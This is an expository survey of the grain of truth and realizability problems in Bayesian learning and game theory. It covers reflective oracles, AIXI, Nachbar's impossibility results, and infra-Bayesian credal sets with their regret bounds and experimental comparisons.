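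The better argument is that adjusting forecasts is usually easier than inventing hypotheses. An alien watching 010101... might never think of the hypothesis that every other bit is 1, but could easily see that a forecast of 1/3 for a 1 is too low. The same method helps the reasoner with two coins. A chart of past forecasts would show that heads came up half the time whether the forecast was near 1/3 or 2/3. Replacing both forecasts with 1/2 gives the same forecasts as a fair coin hypothesis, even if the reasoner never thought of one.

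Against this, Demski points out that calibration is computationally hard in general, so people may not be even roughly calibrated. The difficulty depends on the test. Checking a chart with ten bands of probability is easy, but the alien who has corrected 1/3 to 1/2 still fails if someone selects only the even-numbered observations, and computable calibration requires passing every such test. No correction works on all sequences, because a forecaster combined with a rule for adjusting its forecasts is another forecaster, and the snow construction defeats that one too. Someone who believes "I can easily become calibrated" therefore believes that the world will not keep producing patterns their corrections miss.

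Demski's definition also covers only the long run, so a forecaster can count as calibrated even if the corrections take a million observations to work. Calibration in this sense is little help to someone who has to act before then.

### Certainty under one's own mixture

When Bayesians give probability 1 to being calibrated or to reaching the truth, the probability comes from their own mixture. Zaffora Blando quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who thinks that this answers anyone who asks why the real sequence should not be in the failure set. The probability is the reasoner's own degree of belief, so the reasoner already believes that the sequence isn't in that set. Zaffora Blando adds that the theorem rules out a kind of scepticism about induction for people who already accept a coherent prior, but gives no external guarantee of success.

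If realizability holds, meaning that the true law has positive prior weight, a reasoner who is certain of learning the truth will do so with chance 1. This is because any event with probability zero under the mixture, including the reasoner's failure, also has probability zero under the true law. The reasoner's certainty doesn't imply realizability, because the reasoner would be just as certain if the true law were missing from its hypotheses.

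Suppose the reasoner with two coins adds "fair coin" to the list of hypotheses. If the coin is fair, the reasoner will become calibrated with chance 1. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, the posterior will concentrate on the 2/3 hypothesis, the nearest of the three, and the reasoner will call heads 67 percent likely when it happens 60 percent of the time. The reasoner gives calibration a probability of 1 both before and after adding the fair coin.

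## When the world to be predicted contains the predictor

Forecasts do not affect how a coin lands, so an observer can assume without contradiction that the coin's true law is among their hypotheses, though this may be unlikely. When a forecast does affect the outcome, the same assumption may be contradictory.

### Builders who read the map

In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it. If the map shows a turn to the east, the road will turn west, and vice versa, so no definite map can be accurate.

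Probabilities don't necessarily help. Suppose the mapmaker prints a probability p that the road will turn east, and the builders turn west if p is at least 1/2 and east otherwise. The true probability of east is then either 0 or 1, and it never equals p. No forecast is accurate because the builders' reaction jumps at 1/2. If their reaction changed continuously with p, at least one forecast would be accurate, since a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself always has a fixed point, a value that it leaves unchanged. For example, if they turned east with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 1/2 would be accurate.

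The mapmaker can still have the truth on the list if there is only one road. Someone who gives "east" a weight of 0.7 and "west" a weight of 0.3 will print 0.7, and the road will turn west, which had a positive weight. The truth can't be on the list if the series of roads is endless. The builders always choose a turn that the map made at most 50 percent likely, so each road at least doubles the weight of the hypothesis that has every turn right. A positive weight that kept doubling would eventually exceed 1, so the true sequence of turns must have started with a weight of zero.

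Putnam's diagonal argument uses the same arithmetic, but its reasoner may avoid defeat, either because the actual world doesn't follow the sequence that defeats it or because it has more computing power than the world. The builders do follow the defeating sequence, and they only have to read the map to do so, so more computing power wouldn't help the mapmaker. Demski and Garrabrant describe the difference by saying that realizability may be an unrealistic assumption in machine learning and an inconsistent one in game theory.

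### Two players who simulate each other

Demski and Garrabrant use rock-paper-scissors as their example from game theory. Suppose both players are computer programs and each has the other's source code. The first runs the second's code to predict its move. That code begins by running the first player's code, which runs the second's again, and so on, so neither program ever makes a move.

The players would still have a problem if they could avoid the infinite loop by somehow foreseeing each other's moves without running any code. If the second player is going to play rock, the first will play paper. The second, foreseeing paper, will play scissors instead, so the first will play rock, the second paper, the first scissors, and the second rock again. There is no pair of moves that both players could foresee and still want to make.

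Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use a simpler game, matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. They point out that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, would not help. A player could use it to predict ordinary programs, but the opponent has the device too, and it can't answer every question about programs that consult it. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

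Game theorists usually get around this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. This is a fixed point, like the forecast of 1/2 for builders who react gradually. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach works by assuming that the players know what the world is like. Players who don't know how their opponents will play have to learn it, and a Bayesian can be sure of learning it only by starting with a suitable prior.

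### Size, computing power and contradiction

A reasoner inside the world is too small to hold a detailed working model of the whole world, since an exact copy of its memory alone would fill its memory. Its size does not rule out a correct statement of how the world works, because a description can be much smaller than what it describes. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own source code, and Fallenstein and colleagues note that the same technique yields two programs that each have the other's source code.

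Vanessa Kosoy's school emphasizes computing power more. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, uses "irreflexivity" for the problem that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. A world that contains the agent is at least as complex as the agent, so the essay concludes that such a world can't be realizable. It applies the same idea to pairs of agents. If a predictor has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob.

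A commenter on the essay doubted that a learner always needs to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives a number to each graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. The other is that it is the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate either number for large graphs in general. But a learner who can choose the graph can ask for the function's value on a graph of 100 points that are all joined to one another. If the value is 100, the first hypothesis is true, and if it is 1, the second is.

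The reply in the thread was that this is correct but mostly immaterial. Outside contrived cases, a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn rarely contains any that are infeasible to calculate. According to the reply, it is extremely implausible that anyone could find a set that people can specify in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn from, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Kosoy had earlier complained in the AXRP interview that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) assumes realizability.

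That is a good reason to expect misspecification in practice. But the graph example shows that "specify" is too strong in the definition of irreflexivity. The learner specified a hypothesis that it couldn't calculate, and even found out that it was true, though it can't forecast the number for the next difficult graph.

A small agent can know the correct physics and still be unable to calculate what it predicts. Suppose the nth flip in a record is heads exactly when digit number 10^n of π is even. This hypothesis takes one line to write down. A reasoner can check it against the first dozen flips, and the matches raise its odds against a fair coin by a factor of 4,096. But the digit for the 30th flip is far beyond the reach of any computer, so the reasoner can do no better than forecast 1/2, even though it is almost certain of the exact law. The guarantees for realizable priors assume that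 the reasoner can calculate the true hypothesis's probabilities as well as write the hypothesis down.

Even when the road contradicts the map, the mapmaker can believe the true hypothesis, which is that the road will turn whichever way the map makes less likely. That direction is easy to work out once the map is finished. A mapmaker who prints a 90 percent chance of east while privately expecting west will predict every such road correctly. The mapmaker's own forecast must be wrong only if it has to match the printed number. Players in a game find it harder to keep their private forecasts separate from what they reveal, because their actions depend on what they expect and their opponents watch those actions.

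### The grain of truth problem

The economists Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players with suitable priors can learn to predict one another. The players repeat the same game forever and see all past moves. Each player knows their own payoffs, has a prior over the strategies that the others might follow, and chooses a strategy that maximizes their expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less. Kalai and Lehrer say that beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. When this condition holds, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately, by the same kind of merging that Blackwell and Dubins described. Since everyone is responding optimally to nearly correct forecasts, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know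 one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

Each player's best strategy depends on that player's prior, and the other players' priors have to include that strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies such that a player whose prior covers the set also has a best response in the set. A set with only one equilibrium strategy for each player would contain the best responses, but the players would have nothing to learn. The set of all possible strategies doesn't work either, because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

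*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Every strategy in the example's set cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently as soon as the opponent defects.

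A patient player who is sure that the opponent will first defect in round 10 does best to first defect in round 9, which is another strategy in the set. The best response is in the set whatever the weights. If each player were certain that the other would first defect in some particular later round, they could not both be right, since each would plan to defect one round before the other. Players who give every strategy some weight avoid this problem. Two such players will either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

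The example fails if we add just one more strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who defected for fear that the opponent was about to, and then realizes that the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat, may do best to return to cooperating. No strategy in the enlarged set does this, because the original strategies never return to cooperating and tit-for-tat never defects first.

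### Why broad beliefs defeat themselves

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this is a general problem. In many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough and each player optimizes, each will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not choose.

The idea is easiest to see in matching pennies with deterministic strategies and players who care only about the current round. Suppose both players give positive weight to every strategy in a set S, and that for each strategy in S, S also contains the one that always shows the opposite side.

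1. The first player wants to match, so the player's strategy b is to show whichever side the opponent seems more likely to show.
2. If b is in S, so is its opposite, b′. The first player therefore gives b′ some positive weight as a strategy that the opponent might be using.
3. Against b′, the first player loses every round. Each time, b′ shows a side that the first player considered at most 50 percent likely, so its weight at least doubles.
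4. A positive weight can't keep doubling, so b is not in S. The opponent gave probability zero to what the first player actually does.

The strategy b′ does to the first player what the road builders did to the mapmaker. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to a wider range of beliefs. It shows that for a large class of games, no beliefs can satisfy a diversity condition, let players learn to predict each other, and include the players' best responses among the strategies considered.

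The argument depends on b being deterministic, because b′ has to know which side b will show. Players who randomize might escape it, but Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found another obstacle. A rational player randomizes between two moves only if both have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose matching on tails is worth 1 to the first player, but matching on heads is worth 1.03, and only the first player knows this. The first player will randomize only if the opponent's probability of heads appears to be exactly 1/2.03, or about 0.4926. The opponent has no way to know that this is the right number. If nature adds a small random amount from a continuous range to everyone's payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero.

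The players therefore almost never randomize. If one player learned to predict the other's definite moves, the first would exploit them, and the other would notice and change, making the prediction wrong. Foster and Young conclude that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. This result is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes the grain of truth, but it gives a reason to doubt that players could ever have one.

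### A second AIXI

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has a very broad prior, yet it also lacks a grain of truth about opponents like itself. Its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, as with the universal prior. Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. The first has the truth among its hypotheses only if a program can approximate from below the second one's probability of showing heads.

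No program can compute the second AIXI's move. To choose a side, the second AIXI compares the expected rewards from heads and tails. These expectations use forecasts, and a forecast is the probability of a longer record divided by the probability of a shorter one. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but as the estimate of the denominator rises, the estimate of the ratio may fall. Also, if heads and tails are equally good, a program that keeps improving its estimates may keep switching between them forever.

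Leike and colleagues cite a proof that optimal policies for such environments are not even *limit computable*. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges on it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Each AIXI therefore lies outside the other's hypothesis space. The hypothesis "my opponent is another AIXI" is short and clear, but it doesn't yield the kind of probabilities that AIXI's prior requires.

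Enlarging the hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem. An agent that planned with hypotheses as hard to compute as AIXI would be even harder to compute, so two such agents would again lie outside each other's classes. Halting oracles form a similar hierarchy, since an oracle that decides whether each machine at one level halts belongs to the level above.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the ladder with a device that answers questions about machines that may consult the same device. They call it a reflective oracle. Each question concerns a machine T, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction p. The question is whether T will output 1 with a probability greater than p. For machines that always finish with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must obey three rules:

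- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

An obvious threat to such a device is a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either constant answer is wrong, because the machine always outputs 0 if the oracle always answers yes and always outputs 1 if the oracle always answers no.

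Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability r. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is above 1/2, this is below 1/2, and the rules require the oracle always to answer no. If r is below 1/2, the rules require it always to answer yes. Only r = 1/2 remains. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the oracle may randomize. (The oracle's coin need not be fair. A machine that asks about 0.3 and does the opposite forces the oracle to answer yes 70 percent of the time.)

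The road builders could defeat any forecast because they could read the exact number and had a definite response to 1/2. A machine with a reflective oracle can never test whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can query whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 3/4, and so on, and ten such queries narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide. But the oracle's answer may be random at the critical value, so the machine can't respond to that value in a fixed way. In effect, the oracle replaces the sudden switch with a range of possible responses, one of which makes the forecast correct. The oracle would not help a mapmaker whose builders read the printed number.

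Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by considering every way of jointly assigning probabilities to the oracle's answers and the machines' outputs. They define a procedure that corrects any assignment in which the answers break the rules or the outputs don't follow from the answers. They use a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment needs no correction.

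An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. If the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0 are u(1) and u(0), both between 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The answer is always yes if action 1 is better and always no if action 0 is better. If they are equally good, any answer will do. The agent asks only one question, so there is no infinite loop.

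In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player's formula equals b, and the second's equals 1 − a. If b were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, and b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, the first would always show tails, so the second would always show heads, and b would be 1. So b must be 1/2. Then a must also be 1/2, since otherwise the second player would always show the same side and b would be 0 or 1. The oracle's random answers therefore produce the Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play an equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. Nobody has to tell the agents which parts of the world are players, because each agent treats the others as ordinary machines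 in its environment.

### The theorems of 2016 and 2025

Leike and colleagues combined these oracles with a broad Bayesian prior. For a fixed reflective oracle, their hypotheses are all the environments that a coin-tossing program with access to the oracle can generate. Some programs never give an output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned, and the oracle assigns the missing part. They proved that, for any prior over this class that a program can approximate from below:

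1. The mixture of all the hypotheses belongs to the class.
2. Some policy that is optimal according to the mixture can run on a program with the same oracle.

A world that contains several of these agents is therefore one of the hypotheses that each agent considers. The oracle removes the two difficulties with AIXI. It fills in the missing probability, so a program can estimate forecasts from above as well as below, and it gives an answer even when two actions are tied. When there is a tie, an optimal policy in the class usually has to be random, because the deterministic optimal policies that exist are typically outside the class.

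Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their search begins with a rough table of answers to the first question, then adds questions and increases the precision. At stage k, a program can check in finite time whether the table obeys the rules for the first k questions, based on k steps of computation. If no extension of the current table passes, the program backtracks. Each early entry changes only finitely many times, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

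It follows that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. Suppose a machine outputs 1 if a given program halts and otherwise runs forever. When asked whether the machine is likely to output 1, the oracle must answer yes if the program halts. But it may also answer yes if the program never halts, so a yes doesn't show that the program halts.

A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play when the players don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads and wins one third. Both could do better, but their dogmatic priors keep them from trying anything else. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, then for any margin ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within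 ε of the best response tends to 1.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which concerns Bayesian players who know the game, not players who use Thompson sampling. The 2025 paper constructs a single strategy, itself computable with the oracle, that gives every strategy in the class at least some fixed share of its own probability. Players who use this strategy as their forecast of each opponent, and respond optimally, satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs, they almost certainly come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium.

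The paper also extends the earlier results from two actions to any finite number. It gives a more complete proof of the Thompson sampling result for players who don't know the game. The strategies are limit computable and work in every computable game, including one long game that never repeats.

Nachbar's argument fails here because the oracle draws a fresh answer for every question. An opponent who tries to do the opposite of the first player by asking the same question may receive a different answer, so the opponent can't reliably succeed when the oracle randomizes. Formally, the class of strategies violates one of Nachbar's conditions, which Wyeth and colleagues call purity. Purity requires that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random one gives more than some minimum probability.

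Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the theorem excludes such payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that because the oracle is free to assign missing probability, it can shift the players' expectations enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Bayesian players can then end up randomizing without setting out to. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round show heads about half the time.

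### One oracle for everyone

These agents can model each other exactly, which irreflexivity forbids, but only because they share an oracle. In matching pennies, for example, each can correctly model the other as a player who shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. One reflective oracle leads the drivers to keep left and another leads them to keep right. If each driver consults a different oracle, both can reason perfectly from its answers and still collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a common oracle. They suggest, speculatively, that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. It also makes sense when an agent models itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans,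 Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions.

The class contains every computable environment, so an agent loses nothing by having an oracle that its environment doesn't use. But the agent still needs unlimited processing power, and Demski and Garrabrant object that it therefore knows all the consequences of its beliefs, as AIXI does. Limit computability does little to make such an agent practical on a real machine. A player could run the search for an oracle and stop after a year, but the theorems don't establish how long the search must run before its answers are good enough to act on.

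## Rules of belief that do not need a true hypothesis

Reflective oracles give players true hypotheses about one another, but only if the players share an oracle and have unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still consider the grain of truth problem open in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Two other theories assume less about what a reasoner starts with. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, probabilities are the prices in a market, and no trader has to understand everything.

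### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, starts from the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the first urn is red more highly than the same ticket on the second urn. They have the same preference when the winning colour is black. No prior can explain both preferences, because a Bayesian must value the red and black tickets on either urn at $100 in total, so the two tickets on the second urn can't both be worth less than their counterparts on the first.

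A credal set can explain it. This is a set of probability distributions used together as one state of belief, and it is closed and convex, which means roughly that it has no missing edges and contains every average of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, it is just an interval. Suppose someone's probabilities for red in the second urn run from 0.4 to 0.6, and they judge each option by its worst case:

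value of a choice = the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives it

Each ticket on the second urn is then worth $40, and each ticket on the first is worth $50. Averaging the interval would give 0.5, which would make tickets on both urns worth $50 again.

Weatherson used a set of priors to show that a person can be modest about learning the truth. Kosoy and Appel treat each credal set as a hypothesis. In Kosoy's example, the hypothesis that every second bit of a sequence is 0 is the set of all distributions that give those zeros probability 1. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says the agent has an ordinary prior over such sets. If the real world fits one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

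### Omega's two questions

Infra-Bayesians illustrate the advantage of this with a bettor called Bob and a powerful predictor called Omega. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, each have a 1/2 probability of the answer yes, independently of each other. Omega chooses which one to ask. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

Bob is a Bayesian. He gives himself an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega knows both answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. Bob's two planned answers are both right with a probability of only 1/4. In all other cases Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong. His real expected payoff per round is

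1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

Bob would not be helped by a different prior as long as he assumes that his choice of bet has no connection with the correct answer. Any prior gives yes a definite probability once he hears the question. Either yes or no then has a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on the likelier answer.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that contains every joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Suppose she plans to say yes to both questions. In one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, so she expects to lose 47.5 cents. Each of her other plans to answer both questions has the same expected loss under a similar distribution. If she bets on only one question, her worst-case expected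 loss is 50 cents. She declines to bet because that guarantees she loses nothing.

Bob could avoid this problem by believing that the answers he would give affect which question Omega asks. If he plans to say yes to A and Omega asks A, he then has to think that the answer is no with probability 3/4. If he had planned to say no, he would have to think that the answer is yes with the same probability. These beliefs look strange because the correct answer seems to depend on his plan, even though it was settled before the game began.

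The strangeness is only a selection effect. Omega tends to ask questions that Bob will get wrong, so being asked a question is evidence that his planned answer to it is wrong. Bob can capture this with a very simple hypothesis, "I will be wrong three times out of four, whatever I plan", so he doesn't need a detailed model of Omega, which irreflexivity might prevent him from having. If he loses 15 of the first 20 rounds, the odds of this hypothesis against "I will be wrong half the time" go up by a factor of about 14. The example therefore refutes only Bayesians who rule out from the start any dependence between being asked a question and being wrong about it. Ingrid's advantage is that she can decline without having thought of the three-in-four hypothesis.

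Ingrid's refusal depends on an assumption too. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set, and would have a guaranteed expected gain of 5 cents. Kosoy points out that with credal sets a random choice can have a better worst case than any definite one. The original theory deliberately does without this option. In the founding post, Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argues that it isn't general enough to assume a source of randomness that the rest of the world can't read. (Diffractor is Appel's pseudonym.)

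Infra-Bayesians also need a device at least as odd as the belief that Bob needs, for problems in which the world reacts to an agent's plan as well as its actions. They consider a set of environments, each with a built-in prediction of the plan, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever departs from that prediction. The worst case is then never an environment whose prediction is wrong, so the agent chooses as if the prediction were always correct. Diffractor calls this the "Nirvana trick" and notes that the simplest version has to be repaired before it works.

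### Updating without forgetting what might have happened

Diffractor uses a small example to show why the obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, goes wrong. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, called Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, called Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

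Saying "tails" after tails helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. That leaves two plans to compare before the toss.

| What to say if the coin lands heads | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads, applying Bayes' rule to each environment changes nothing, because both gave heads the same probability. Either word now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

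Kosoy and Appel solve this by keeping a record of what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Each distribution comes with a scale λ and an offset b, and the value of an action is

λ × (expected reward from now on) + b

After heads, λ is 1/2 in both environments, while b is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. These values match the table, so the agent still prefers "tails". In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent with this rule and confirmed that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its beliefs contain a single distribution.

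### The realizability that remains

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but "true" now means only that the world never leaves the credal set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls this form of realizability "much weaker and more realistic". Several hypotheses can be true at once. Including the set of all distributions as a hypothesis makes the assumption trivially true, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst payoff the agent could get, so a useful guarantee requires a true hypothesis that excludes some distributions.

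Kosoy's main example is a city with one road from a residential area to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. An algorithm sets the traffic lights each day to keep waiting times short. It assumes that the expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. It assumes nothing about how residents divide their trips between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. A hypothesis is a pair of values for these two averages, and its credal sets contain every pattern of traffic that has them.

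The theorems compare the algorithm with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the world will do within its limits. For a hypothesis h and an action x, let h(x) be the set of distributions that h allows after x. Then

V = max over x of ( min over P in h(x) of the expected reward under P )

is the best reward per round that anyone who knows h can guarantee. The regret after T rounds is T × V, with V calculated from the true hypothesis, minus the algorithm's expected total reward. Kosoy proved in 2024 that for a broad class of problems in which the constraints are linear, including the traffic lights, regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the number of days goes up a hundredfold, the total shortfall goes up about tenfold, so the shortfall per day drops to about a tenth.

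Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to arbitrary sets of such hypotheses. They identified which of these sets an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to some power below 1. They also covered tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot among people whose behaviour it can't predict. Their algorithms may take too long to run in practice.

Kosoy and Pathak addressed that in 2026 for a special case of the linear problem. The simpler of their two methods starts with a narrow estimate of what the world can do, so its guarantees look too good at first. It picks the action with the best apparent guarantee, repeats it for a block of rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average fits the estimate, the guarantee roughly holds. Otherwise the method widens the estimate, which can happen only a limited number of times. It may never learn the whole hypothesis, because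 the world may never do some of the things the hypothesis allows, but then missing them does no harm. The regret of this method grows like T^(2/3), and a refined version achieves √T in a practical amount of time. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slight generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have none known.

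In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* judged the general guarantees provable at the time to be "pretty weak", but considered it plausible that the theory would bring researchers closer to an answer. These later theorems are stronger, but they do not address the difficulty in Leike's example of a lever that might end all rewards forever. In the traffic problem, the same actions and guarantees are available every morning, so no experiment can do permanent harm.

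### The price of caution

Aryal and colleagues measured how much worst-case reasoning reduces an agent's payoff. Their agents chose between two levers, one of which paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and planned for the worse of the two worlds.

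| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

(The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward.)

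The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent that pulled the worse lever 99 times, losing 0.4 each time, would have a regret of 39.6. Whether protection against a wrong prior in risky worlds is worth the higher regret in mostly safe ones depends on how much one trusts the prior, and someone worried about misspecification can't say how much they trust it.

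In another of their experiments, the first lever paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever because its worst case is better. It would keep doing so even if the first lever had paid more often for years. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is justified because an adversary could make the first lever attractive and then lower its payoff as soon as the agent switched, but if no adversary exists, the agent is ignoring good evidence.

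The rule's caution depends on whether the designer includes a possible disaster in the same credal set as ordinary life or treats it as a separate hypothesis with its own probability. Suppose one plan pays 10 and another pays 6, unless a meteor strikes, in which case both pay nothing. If the meteor is in the same credal set as ordinary life, both plans have a worst case of zero and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent, the plans are worth 9.9 and 5.94, and the agent picks the first. The theory doesn't specify which uncertainties should get a probability, so the designer has to decide.

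### Evidence that changes nothing

A wide credal set can also prevent learning. Suppose the observer with the hypotheses Low, Fair and High has no reason to favour any particular weights and so adopts every possible prior over the three. The forecasts for the next flip range from 1/4 to 3/4. If the coin then lands heads 100 times in a row, the odds of High against Low are multiplied by 3^100. But the set includes priors that started with odds of 1 to 3^200, and these still favour Low over High by 3^100 to 1. The forecasts still range from 1/4 to 3/4, and no amount of evidence will narrow that range.

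Philosophers call this belief inertia. Some people adopt sets of probabilities because they think beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence, and inertia is awkward for them. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that inertia is much more common than people had realized, and hard to avoid without giving up that view.

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses the same objection and recommends "near-ignorance" sets instead of the set of all distributions. For instance, the observer could accept only priors that give each of the three hypotheses at least 1 percent. After updating on 20 heads in a row, every prior in this set gives High a probability of at least 97 percent. The observer can learn again, but only by adopting a sharp limit of 1 percent. No evidence supports that limit over one of 0.1 percent, which is Vallinder's point.

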